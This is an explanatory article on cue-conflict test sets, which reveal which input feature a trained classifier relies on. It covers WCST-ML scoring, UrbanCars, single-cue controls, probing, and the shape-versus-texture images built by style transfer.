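# Cue-conflict test sets: finding out which input feature a classifier relies on

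## What a cue-conflict test shows that ordinary accuracy cannot

A cue-conflict test set is a collection of inputs used to find out which property of an input a classifier relies on. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, and an input's label is the category it should get. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and nobody writes the rule they follow. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its answers on labelled examples are correct, and the network can get them right by using any property that goes along with the label in those examples. The usual check is accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that were not used in training. High accuracy shows that the network has found a rule that works on this kind of data, but it doesn't show which rule.

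Which feature a classifier relies on matters when the data change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. Held-out scans from the original hospitals carried the same tokens, so measuring accuracy on them could not reveal the problem.

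### One toy problem, three possible rules

Suppose a training set contains only large red squares, labelled "class 1", and small blue circles, labelled "class 2". A network trained on this set scores 100% on a test made up of more large red squares and small blue circles. A rule based on size, colour, shape or some mixture of them would also score 100%. More test items of the same sort would not show which rule the network uses, because all these rules agree on every one of them.

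A large blue circle has the size of class 1 but the colour and shape of class 2. If the network classifies it as class 1, colour and shape cannot have decided the result. If the network classifies it as class 2, it is not using size alone, but this item does not show whether colour or shape decided the result. With two classes and three properties, at least two properties must indicate the same class on any item, so identifying the deciding property takes several items.

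| Test item | Answer by size | Answer by colour | Answer by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red square (ordinary) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large blue circle | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Small red circle | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Small blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A network that strictly follows one rule reproduces one column. A network that answers "class 2" on all three odd items matches no column. It may be taking a majority vote among the properties, or it may just answer "class 2" to anything unfamiliar. The mirror-image items (small red square, large blue square, large red circle) distinguish these explanations, since a majority vote gives "class 1" on all of them. Using more classes also reduces the number of test items needed. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) uses three classes that differ in scale, shape and colour, so a single small blue triangle gets a different answer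 under each rule.

A *cue* is a property of the input that could predict the label, whether or not anyone meant it to. In the example, size, colour and shape are the *candidate cues*, which the tester has listed as possible explanations. The red squares and blue circles form an *ambiguous training set*, in which two or more cues predict the label equally well, so the data do not determine which to use.

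The large blue circle is a *conflict item*, an input on which the candidate cues point to different labels. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines the conflict set for two cues as all inputs on which they point to different labels. The error rate on that set then serves as a measure of bias towards the unintended cue, provided the classes are balanced. This works with two labels because every wrong answer on the set matches the unintended cue, whereas with more labels a wrong answer may match neither cue.

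The large blue circle also introduces a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. The training set contained no large circles and nothing both large and blue. Conflict items for a fully ambiguous training set always involve such a shift, but many shifts involve no conflict. For example, large red squares on a new background are shifted, but their size, colour and shape still indicate the same class.

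A shift without conflict is less informative, as another toy problem from Geirhos and colleagues helps to show. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so a network could pass the ordinary test by using shape, the number of white pixels, or location. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the class. That drop rules out a working shape rule but does not by itself show which other feature the network used. If the stars and moons swapped positions, a network that relies on location should get nearly every image wrong. A score near zero is much harder to explain in other ways than a score near one half.

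A cue-conflict test makes it harder, but not impossible, to misidentify the feature a classifier relies on. Squares have corners and circles do not, so a network that looks only for corners would also produce the results in the table's shape column. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020), which applied the same kind of test to the language model BERT, treats this as a fundamental limitation of the design, because new test data can rule out a particular rival rule, but some other rule with the same predictions may always remain.

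### A preference needs two readable cues

If the network's answers follow the colour column, the reason may be that the images are too small for it to tell a square from a circle. Colour would then be the only usable cue, and we couldn't conclude that the network would still rely on colour over shape if it could distinguish the shapes.

A *single-cue control*, a test in which only one cue is present or informative, guards against this by showing whether the model can use that cue at all. For shape, the items could be medium-sized grey squares and circles. For colour, they could be medium-sized red and blue blobs of no particular shape.

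A network that learned the colour rule may fail the grey-shapes test even if it can distinguish squares from circles, because nothing in training required it to connect shape with the labels. Success on grey shapes is good evidence that the trained network can use shape, but failure could mean either that it can't distinguish the shapes or that it never learned to connect them with the labels. Training a fresh copy of the same network on data in which only shape distinguishes the classes helps separate these explanations. If the copy learns the task, the original network could also have learned to use shape.

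Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested whether the language model RoBERTa would classify sentences by a grammatical property, such as the form of the main verb, or by a superficial one, such as whether "the" comes before "a". Before setting two properties against each other, they trained the model on each one alone as a control, and they counted preferences only for models that passed. They dropped some properties altogether, including whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, which only the most heavily pretrained of their models could learn to detect.

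Models that had seen little text in pretraining (the general training on raw text that comes before any particular task) followed the superficial property when both it and the grammatical property fitted the data. The controls showed that these models could classify by grammatical properties when no superficial property fitted the data. Without the controls, it would have been natural to conclude that the models knew no grammar. According to Warstadt and colleagues, models learned to detect grammatical properties much earlier in pretraining, and further pretraining mostly made them more likely to use those properties.

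Passing a control on clean items may not be enough, because a cue that is readable in isolation can become unreadable when combined with another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points to a widely used set of images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In one image, a keyboard is unrecognisable because it has been given the texture of an elephant. If a network labels that image "elephant", this is no evidence of a preference for texture over shape.

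*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) builds controls into the standard test by scoring every model on four sets of images. In the matched set, object and texture go together as they did in training, while in the conflict set they indicate different classes. The other two sets each weaken one cue, leaving mainly the object or mainly the texture. If a model's answers on the conflict set mostly follow one cue, researchers can compare that result with the model's performance when each cue is nearly alone.

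### Encoded, needed, dominant

Even with good controls, a conflict test measures only a cue's *dominance*, meaning how strongly the cue determines the model's answer when cues disagree. People often confuse dominance with two other properties. A cue is *encoded* if information about it is present somewhere inside the model, and the model's *reliance* on a cue is how far its performance on ordinary inputs depends on that cue.

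An invented network for the toy problem shows how much the answers can differ. It adds 3 points for red and subtracts 3 for blue, adds 2 for large and subtracts 2 for small, and outputs "class 1" whenever the total is above zero. It also internally encodes whether the object is a square or a circle, but this doesn't affect the total.

- An ordinary large red square scores 5 and a small blue circle scores −5, so held-out accuracy is 100%.
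- A large blue object scores −1 and a small red one scores 1. Colour wins every conflict with size.
- With all colour removed, large objects score 2 and small ones −2. Accuracy is still 100%.

Colour is the dominant cue in this network, but the network's ordinary accuracy does not depend on colour because it can use size instead. The network also encodes shape, but shape never affects its answers.

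In real networks too, the feature that is easiest to recover from a network's internal activity may not be the one the network relies on. To find out what a network encodes, researchers freeze it and train a small extra classifier, a probe, to predict some property from that activity. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) applied this method to AlexNet, an image classifier that tends to answer by texture when shape and texture conflict. The probe recovered an image's shape 77.9% of the time and its texture only 65.6% of the time, so anyone judging by the probe alone would have wrongly concluded that AlexNet favors shape. In ResNet-50, a later network with the same tendency to answer by texture, the probe recovered shape 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9% of the time.

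Probes can recover properties even from a network that has learned nothing. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) showed pictures of large letters made up of small letters to an AlexNet with random starting weights. A probe on its last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for local patterns) identified both the large letter and the small one more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. The network had no classification rule, so recovering a property with a probe does not show that a rule uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reached the same conclusion for language, using synthetic tests in which probes extracted, with high accuracy, properties that the task did not require.

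Encoding and use are somewhat related, though. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two properties predicted the label equally well, one property was always much easier to recover afterward than the other, which was sometimes harder to recover than before training.

Researchers disagree about whether the cue that dominates in a conflict test is the one the network relies on. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) reported that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tended to classify conflict images by texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. With texture smoothed away, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the photographs into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces,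 which destroys local shape, the network kept 28%. They argue that a cue can win a conflict because it is more conspicuous, even if it isn't the one the network needs.

The two results contradict each other less than the two titles do. A network can follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still classify images by shape when most of the texture is gone, much as the invented network could work without colour. I would also treat the 80% with some caution, since by the same paper's measures a filter of this kind removes only about half of the texture.

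### Auditing a model, or studying how models learn

People use conflict items for two purposes, which support different conclusions. One is to audit a finished model. An auditor takes a network that is already in use, shows it large blue circles and finds that it classifies them by colour. That may be all a prospective user needs to know, but it does not explain why the network relies on colour. Colour may have been the more reliable guide in the training data, or it may have been equally reliable and easier to learn. For a network trained on ImageNet, the auditor can hardly tell which, because, as Hermann and Lampinen note, nobody controlled or recorded how shape, texture and label are correlated in that dataset.

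The other purpose is to find out which cue a learning procedure favors when several predict the label equally well. The experimenter deliberately builds such a training set, trains a model on it, and then tests the model on the conflict items. Since the training data cannot explain the result, the explanation must lie in the procedure: the network's design, the way training adjusts it, and its starting weights. This tendency is usually called *inductive bias*, a learner's preference among the rules that fit its examples equally well.

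A claim about what a training procedure tends to produce needs repeated runs, because one trained network is only one sample of its results. Scimeca and colleagues trained three quite different kinds of network ten times each from different random starts, and on their images of simple shapes all three kinds favoured colour over the other features. This supports a claim about how such networks learn from such images, but it provides little evidence about any particular network trained on photographs.

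Some experiments fall between the two. Warstadt and colleagues took pretrained language models and briefly trained them further on ambiguous sentences, so the pretrained model was the learner under study. For this reason, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* separates two kinds of evidence. In the first, the experimenters vary the link between texture and label throughout a network's training. In the second, they keep the network's image-processing part fixed and vary the link only while fitting a small classifier on top of it. The second kind tests how easily a texture rule can be fitted to what the network already encodes, but doesn't show how the network came to encode it.

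### Where the design comes from

The method is older than its use on neural networks. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Grant and Berg devised in 1948, a person matches cards to four key cards by colour, form or number, and is told only "right" or "wrong". After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning (Nyhus and Barceló, *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment*, 2009). *The Reliability of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in Clinical Practice* (Kopp, Lange and Steinke, 2019) describes a later version that removed every card sharing more than one attribute with a key card, so that each match showed which attribute the person was using. Scimeca and colleagues named their set-up after this test, though they measure which rule a network picks up rather than how readily people abandon one. Studies of word learning are closer to the network version.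 In 1988 Landau, Smith and Jones showed three-year-olds a blue wooden U-shaped object, called it a "dax", and asked which other objects were daxes; the children went by shape over size and material. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes a repeat with a border collie called Gable, who went by size in all ten trials, and by texture when the researchers tested him again about five months later. The idea of ambiguous training data comes from linguistics. The "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) traces to Chomsky, holds that children must bring some bias of their own, because they reliably arrive at the right grammar even though the speech they hear fits many. Wilson's *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias* (2006) turned this argument into an experimental method, the "poverty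 of the stimulus method". Wilson taught adults a language game in which a "k" sound became "ch" before the vowel of "cape", then tested them on the vowel of "keep", which the game had not included. They extended the change to the new vowel, whereas people who had learned it with "keep" did not extend it to "cape". Warstadt and colleagues based their design for language models on this experiment.

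## Choosing the candidate cues and crossing them

Scimeca and colleagues generalised the toy problem of squares and circles into what they call the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for Machine Learners (WCST-ML). The tester picks K candidate cues and gives each the same number of values, L, which is also the number of classes. For example, if the cues are colour (red, green, blue), shape (square, ellipse, triangle) and scale (small, medium, large), then K and L are both 3. If we number each cue's values in the order listed, we can describe every image by K numbers, so a large red ellipse is (1, 2, 3).

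The training set contains only images whose cue values all have the same number, and that number is the label. Small red squares are class 1, medium green ellipses class 2 and large blue triangles class 3. Scimeca and colleagues call this the *diagonal* set, because its combinations lie on the diagonal of the grid of all possible combinations. Every cue predicts the label perfectly, so the training set is fully ambiguous. The test set covers the whole grid. With K cues that each take L values, the grid has L^K cells, and only L of them lie on the diagonal.

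Off the diagonal no answer is simply correct, so the tester marks the same answers K times, once against each cue. The *unbiased accuracy* for cue k is the model's accuracy when cue k supplies the right answers, averaged equally over all cells:

acc_k = (1 / L^K) × Σ Pr[ f(X) = i_k ]

Here f(X) is the model's answer to an image X from a given cell, i_k is that cell's value on cue k, and the sum runs over all L^K cells. (The paper writes the denominator as L^k, but it should be L^K, the number of terms in the sum.) Each cell counts equally however many images it holds, so common combinations of cue values don't outweigh rare ones.

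### The scores of a model that follows one cue

Scimeca and colleagues state that a model scores 1 on cue k if and only if it always answers according to cue k, and that such a model scores 1/L on every other cue. They omit the proof, which is short.

If the model always answers by cue k, every term in the sum is 1, so the average is 1. Conversely, no term can exceed 1, so an average of 1 means the model follows cue k in every cell. If we score the same answers against a different cue m, they are correct only in cells where k and m have the same value. There are L choices for that shared value and L^(K−2) ways to fill in the remaining cues, so there are L^(K−1) such cells. Dividing by the total of L^K cells gives an average of 1/L.

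Therefore, no model can score 100% on two cues at once. In a test with three values per cue, a model that strictly follows colour will also agree with shape 33% of the time by coincidence, so a 33% score on shape is not evidence that the model uses shape.

A model that guesses, or gives the same answer to every image, also scores 1/L on every cue. Mixed rules produce intermediate scores. With three cues and three values, a model that takes a majority vote, and picks a cue at random when all three disagree, matches each cue in an average of 17 of the 27 cells, or 63%. Different rules can also produce the same average scores. A model that picks one of the three cues at random for each image matches each cue in an average of 15 cells, or 56%. A model that takes a majority vote on a random three quarters of the images and guesses on the rest gets the same scores. The tester has to look at the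 results for individual cells to tell these two models apart.

### What a single answer can show

With three cues, all three agree in L cells, exactly two agree in 3L(L−1), and all three differ in L(L−1)(L−2).

| Values per cue (L) | Cells | All agree | Exactly two agree | All different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 36 | 24 |

With three values, only 6 cells out of 27 let the tester read the cue off a single answer, whatever the answer is. In the 18 cells where two cues agree, an answer that sides with the pair leaves two cues in the running. (An answer that sides with the odd one out does point to a single cue.)

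Even in the six best cells, where the three cues all take different values, every possible answer matches some cue, so the tester can't tell a guess from an answer based on a cue. Adding a fourth value to each cue fixes this, because a cell where the cues all differ then leaves one answer that matches none of them, and the tester can measure how often the model gives it.

The human card test has this four-value layout. *Executive function and bilingualism in young and older adults* describes 64 cards, with the four key cards on the diagonal: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow plus signs and four blue circles. The later version without ambiguous cards corresponds to the 24 all-different cells. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used cards of that kind to test Centaur, a model meant to stand in for human participants. Ambiguous cards can also be used to vary the difficulty.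 *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes a version for language models with no ambiguous cards, with one right after each rule change, or with only ambiguous cards after the first.

If there are more cues than values, at least two cues must share a value in every cell. Four cues with three values each make 81 cells, and even in the 36 most informative ones, two cues share a value.

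### Two values: reading cells together

When each cue has only two values, every conflict among three cues is two against one, as in the toy problem. The tester then has to compare three groups of cells, one for each cue that can disagree with the other two, and measure how often the model's prediction matches the lone cue. This rate is zero if the model takes a strict majority vote of the cues.

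*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) includes a test of this kind called UrbanCars, a set of images built from photographs. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. All three can be "urban" or "country": a sedan or a truck, an alley or a forest road, a fire hydrant or a cow. The label is the type of car. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so the cues are not fully ambiguous and the car predicts the label better than the other two. The test set gives all eight combinations equal weight.

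A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 97.6% on images mixed as in training. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background disagreed with the car, by 11.2 when only the object did, and by 69.2 when both did. Since there are only two possible answers, these drops convert directly into shares for the lone cue:

| Cue standing alone | Answers that side with it |
|---|---|
| Car | 28.4% |
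| Background | 17.7% |
| Object | 13.6% |

This network behaves more like a majority vote than like any single-cue rule. It gets the car wrong most of the time when the background and the object both conflict with it. Its unbiased accuracies, calculated from the same figures, are about 74% for the car, 69% for the background and 67% for the object, while a strict majority vote would give 75% on each. Those three averages alone could wrongly suggest that the network relies mainly on the car.

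Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses how this happens in a simple linear model, where each cue adds its weight to the class it points to and the model picks the class with the larger total. In one version, a cue's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. At 95% reliability, the background and the object would each weigh about 2.9. Suppose the car type were right 99% of the time, for a weight of 4.6. The model would then follow the car type when either the background or the object conflicts with it, but not when both do, because together they weigh 5.9. A tester who starts from images where all three cues agree, and changes the background and the object one at a time, would see no change in the answer and might wrongly conclude that the model relies on neither. Alavi points out that a search for shortcuts can stop too early for this reason.

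### Which cues won

Scimeca and colleagues ran their design on two image collections, DSprites and UTKFace. DSprites consists of simple computer-drawn shapes on a black background, in every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 1,024 positions. The researchers added four colours and tested shape, scale, orientation and colour against each other, using three values of each. UTKFace consists of photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, and here each cue had two values.

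They trained three kinds of network on the diagonal sets, ten times each: a plain feed-forward network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer ResNet, and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

On DSprites, all three kinds of network had an unbiased accuracy near 100% for colour. In the feed-forward network and the transformer, the other three cues sat at 33.3%, as the proposition requires. The ResNet also relied somewhat on scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On the faces, no cue dominated to that degree, and Scimeca and colleagues suspected that the networks were also using something not on the list. All three kinds of network still relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The researchers' explanation is that networks favour cues that a simpler function can capture.

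When a network relies only on colour, the other cues all score 1/L, so their scores cannot show which cue would come second. Scimeca and colleagues therefore removed the leading cue from the list of candidates and trained again. Scale then became the dominant cue on DSprites and gender on UTKFace, and the order of the remaining cues did not change. This rerun is worth repeating whenever one cue dominates so completely, since someone who removes colour from a real dataset will want to know which cue the network is likely to use next.

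The bottom of the DSprites ranking is less certain. In a separate experiment, the same team trained ResNets of various sizes to predict one cue at a time. About 1,200 parameters (adjustable numbers) were enough for colour, but even the largest network they tried, with about 273,000, could not fully learn the orientation labels. Orientation may therefore rank low because the networks could hardly detect it, a problem that single-cue controls are meant to reveal.

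*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with two of the same authors, added a third collection, CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities. The team trained 100 ResNet-18 networks on each collection. All 100 relied on colour on DSprites, on ethnicity on UTKFace, and on pale skin rather than an oval face on CelebA. These counts are less absolute than they sound, because the team assigned each network to whichever cue had its highest score. A network that leaned only slightly towards ethnicity counts the same as one that used nothing else.

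### Full crossing or conflict cells only

A full crossing shows how the cues combine. It also includes the diagonal, the cells where all the cues agree, and a model that has learned the task should still do well there. If it fails, something is wrong with the test images and the conflict results mean little. But six cues with three values each make 729 cells, and each cell needs enough images for a usable estimate.

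With two cues, testers lose little by scoring only the conflict cells, provided they check matching items separately. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* does this for digits drawn in textures, with ten values of each. After training in which texture always matched the digit, classifiers got 98.7% of matched items right. On conflict items, they gave the digit's label 0.5% of the time and the texture's label 97.5% of the time. In a full crossing, where one cell in ten lies on the diagonal, the same answers would give an unbiased accuracy of about 10.3% for the digit and 97.6% for the texture. Both versions carry the same information, but 0.5% is easier to read than 10.3%, which the reader has to compare with a floor of 10%.

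With three or more cues, leaving out some combinations can hide the combined effect of two cues, as it would in UrbanCars. Testing only images where a single shortcut conflicts with the car would have shown drops of 15 and 11 points, but not the much larger drop when both conflict with it.

A compromise for long lists of cues is to cross them two at a time. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) uses images of digits that vary in position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture. One of its studies trained a network on images in which two of these cues were perfectly correlated and the other four varied at random, then tested it on the six cells of a three-by-three grid where the two cues conflicted. It repeated this for all 30 ordered pairs of target cue and competing cue. In these pairings, a ResNet-18 relied more on position than on any other cue, and less on texture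 than on any other.

Crossing cues two at a time takes fewer images and gives results that are easy to interpret, but it cannot show when two weak cues together outweigh a strong one. For three or four cues, a full crossing is usually worth the extra images.

Leaving a cue off the list can be a worse mistake than leaving out cells. Li and colleagues tried a training method that gives extra weight to the groups of images a network does worst on, and gave it information only about the backgrounds. The drop in accuracy from an unusual background shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the drop from an unusual object grew from 11.3 points to 26.9. A test that crossed only car and background would have shown only the improvement.

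### Drawn, resampled or pasted images

A tester who draws the images by computer can make as many as needed for every combination of cue values and vary each cue without changing the others. But the cue a classifier relies on for coloured shapes on a black background may not be the one it relies on for photographs.

Resampling means selecting existing images so that the chosen labels vary together in training but not in the test. The images are real, but the tester can use only combinations that someone has photographed, and selection quickly reduces the number of usable images. In the follow-up study, the diagonal training set for UTKFace contained 1,634 of the 23,708 photographs. Labels also correlate with other properties of the photographs. If the younger people in a collection tend to have sharper pictures, a network that seems to rely on age may be relying on sharpness, and selecting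 images by their age, gender and ethnicity labels will not separate the two.

Li and colleagues compromised by pasting photographs of cars and objects onto photographs of backgrounds. This produces fairly realistic images for every combination of cues. It also allows a stricter comparison, because the layers remain available separately. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) replaces only the background of an UrbanCars image, leaving the car, the object and their positions unchanged. Any change in the classifier's answer must then come from the new background, or from how it meets the edges of the pasted car and object, rather than from a difference between two cars.

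Scimeca and colleagues stress that the cues need not be independent of each other or meaningful to people. The method only needs labelled examples of every combination, but this still limits which cues a tester can choose. For example, a tester cannot cross "square" with "has no corners", because no shape is both.

### How many values, and which ones

WCST-ML gives every cue the same number of values. This lets each cue's values line up one to one with the labels on the diagonal, and keeps a coincidental match from being more likely for some cues than for others. Eulig and colleagues follow the same rule so that the number of values cannot explain a difference between cues.

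The cue with the fewest values therefore limits how many values every cue can use. UTKFace has labels for five ethnic groups but only two genders, and age can be divided into any number of bands. Including gender reduced L to 2, which removed every cell in which all three cues differ. A tester who cares mainly about age and ethnicity might do better to test that pair separately with more values.

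The choice of values matters just as much, and no choice is neutral. Red, green and blue are far apart, but three similar shades of green would make colour a much harder cue, and a network might well rely on scale instead. Eulig and colleagues say that their values are arbitrary and that their results do not rank the cues in general. They averaged over five random selections of values, which keeps one lucky choice from deciding the outcome. They also trained networks on data where only one cue predicted the label. A ResNet-18 reached at least 99% on every cue except texture, where it reached 62%, so when networks relied on the other cue in a pair with texture, that is weak evidence of a preference.

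Continuous cues also create borderline cases, which don't arise with discrete cues such as square versus ellipse. Scimeca and colleagues divided age and orientation into intervals with equal numbers of images, so two people born a year apart can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. This may partly explain why age and orientation both came last in their rankings. Leaving a gap between the intervals, for example by using only people under 25 and over 50, would make the comparison fairer, but it would exclude still more of the photographs.

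### Everything else at random

Properties that are not under test should carry no information about the label. Scimeca and colleagues let them vary at random in both training and test images, so when they tested only shape and colour, the size, orientation and position of the shapes varied. Holding these properties constant would also stop a network from using them, but then the result would apply only to, say, small upright shapes in the middle of the picture.

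Random variation in the images can make one cue easier to learn than another. If a shape can appear anywhere in the image, a plain feed-forward network has to learn it separately in each position, but it can easily pick up the shape's colour wherever it appears. If the network then relies more on colour than on shape, the random positions may be part of the reason. A tester can check by repeating the run with the position fixed.

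A property that accompanies a cue is also easy to overlook. If each texture in a test has its own colours, a network that seems to rely on texture may be relying on colour. The digit experiments in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* include versions in greyscale, with one fixed palette for all images, and with a new random palette for each image. In all of these versions, the more reliably texture had matched the digit in training, the more classifiers still followed texture and the less they followed the digit.

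## Building conflict images: the shape and texture test

In ordinary photographs, a cat nearly always comes with cat fur, so a network that recognises cats may be using the outline, the fur or both. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues built the best-known test that puts shape and texture in conflict, and described it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, scan an image for small patterns and combine them over many layers. They could still classify images after scrambling had destroyed the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches. This suggested that they might rely on texture, although many researchers thought that they combined edges into wheels and windows, and wheels and windows into cars.

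### Why silhouettes and line drawings were not enough

The team first tried removing texture. They collected 160 colour photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car, bottle and knife. They turned each photograph into a silhouette by filling the object with black, and into a line drawing with a program that traces edges. People and networks recognised almost all the original photographs and their greyscale versions. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on the line drawings.

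These results fit the idea that networks need texture, but they don't establish it. The networks were trained on colour photographs, with no black shapes or sketches on a white page. They may have failed because the texture was missing or because the whole image looked so unlike their training data, which was also the problem with the stars and moons.

The team therefore turned to conflict images, which would have the shape of one object and the texture of another but still look something like photographs.

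### From 208 source images to 1,280 conflict images

The shapes came from the object photographs. For the textures, the team collected another 48 photographs, three per category. An animal's texture is easy to find, since a close-up of elephant skin is enough. A bottle has no obvious texture, so they used photographs of many bottles side by side. They define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere, which is roughly true of many bottles together but not of a single bottle.

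They then screened the object and texture photographs with four networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and replaced any that at least one network misclassified. For texture, this works as a single-cue control, because it shows that all four networks can recognise elephant skin without an elephant's outline. The screening is weaker for shape, because the object photographs also contain texture, so a network could pass by recognising the fur. Only the silhouettes and line drawings showed shape alone, and the networks had trouble classifying them.

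The team combined the sources using style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. Style transfer uses a network already trained to recognise objects. Each layer of this network contains many filters, and each filter responds to one kind of pattern anywhere in the image.

1. The program runs the object photograph through the network and stores the filters' responses at each position. These responses are the "content".
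2. It runs the texture photograph through the network and, for each pair of filters i and j in a layer, calculates G_ij = Σ F_i(p) × F_j(p). Here F_i(p) is the response of filter i at position p, and the sum runs over all positions. These sums are the "style".
3. It adjusts the pixels of a new image, little by little, until the content is close to that of the object photograph and the style is close to that of the texture photograph.

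Suppose one filter responds to orange and another to dark stripes. If we multiply their responses at each position and add up the products, the sum is large for a photograph of tiger fur because both filters respond in the same places. The sum shows that orange and dark stripes occur together, but not where they occur.

One of the resulting images has the outline and face of a cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 classified the original cat photograph as "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1%. It classified the combined image as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and the next two most probable labels were a kind of lemur and a black swan.

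The 160 objects and 48 textures can be combined in 7,680 ways. The team made five images for each of the 256 pairings of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, for a total of 1,280 images, which one person can classify in 47 minutes. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. The remaining 1,200 are conflict items, and they cover every pairing of different categories.

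The images amount to far fewer than 1,200 independent tests, because each texture photograph appears in about 27 images on average. If one of the three clock textures is unusually easy to recognise, it affects about a third of the images with a clock texture.

### What people and networks chose

Ten people classified the conflict images in a laboratory. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise that limits how much longer the brain can work on it. Participants had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The team told them there was no right or wrong answer. The four networks classified the same images, and the team converted their answers from ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the 16 categories.

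The usual score for this test is the *shape bias*, which is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

| Who classified the images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 81% |

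The human preference for shape was hard to change. The researchers told ten other people to ignore the textures, and their answers were almost exactly like those of the first group. They told another ten to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, but this group still showed a substantial shape bias.

The last row of the table comes from an attempt to change a network's preference through its training data. Stylized-ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserves the shapes, but texture no longer predicts the label. Training on this set raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The team made the training and test images with different style-transfer programs, so the rise does not depend on the quirks of one program.

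They also checked that texture was no longer enough to classify the new training images, using BagNets, networks that process only small patches of an image and therefore can't use its overall shape. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. After training on the stylised version, its top-five accuracy on stylised images was only 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for a ResNet-50.

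Training on painted photographs appears to teach a network more than just to ignore paint. Kim and colleagues later scored networks from 0 to 1 on how highly they ranked the right label for plain contour drawings, which contain no paint. A ResNet-50 trained on both painted and ordinary photographs scored 0.73, compared with 0.56 for the standard version, so it had become better at recognising shapes even in images without paint.

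### What comes along with the texture

Researchers still use these images and others like them. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports shape bias on this kind of image, calculated with the same formula, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) describes a similar conflict set made from TinyImageNet, a smaller collection of photographs. Any flaw in how the images are built can affect many later results.

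Burgert and colleagues object that the texture half of each image also contains colours and local shapes, such as short contours and parts of outlines. Their example is a boat that has taken on the texture of chairs. The method causes this because some of the filters that define "style" respond to colours, and filters in deeper layers respond to larger patterns, including parts of objects. The crowded texture photographs make the problem worse. If a network labels a car with a bottle texture "bottle", it may have recognised the shape of the small bottles in the texture.

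Burgert and colleagues also object to the background. Style transfer matches texture statistics over the whole picture, and the white area around the object has almost no content to preserve, so the texture fills it. They point to an airplane surrounded by clock texture. If the airplane covers a fifth of the picture, the texture has five times as much area as the shape. CNNs add up local evidence from across an image, so the extra texture could push them towards the texture answer even if they had no preference for texture on an object's surface.

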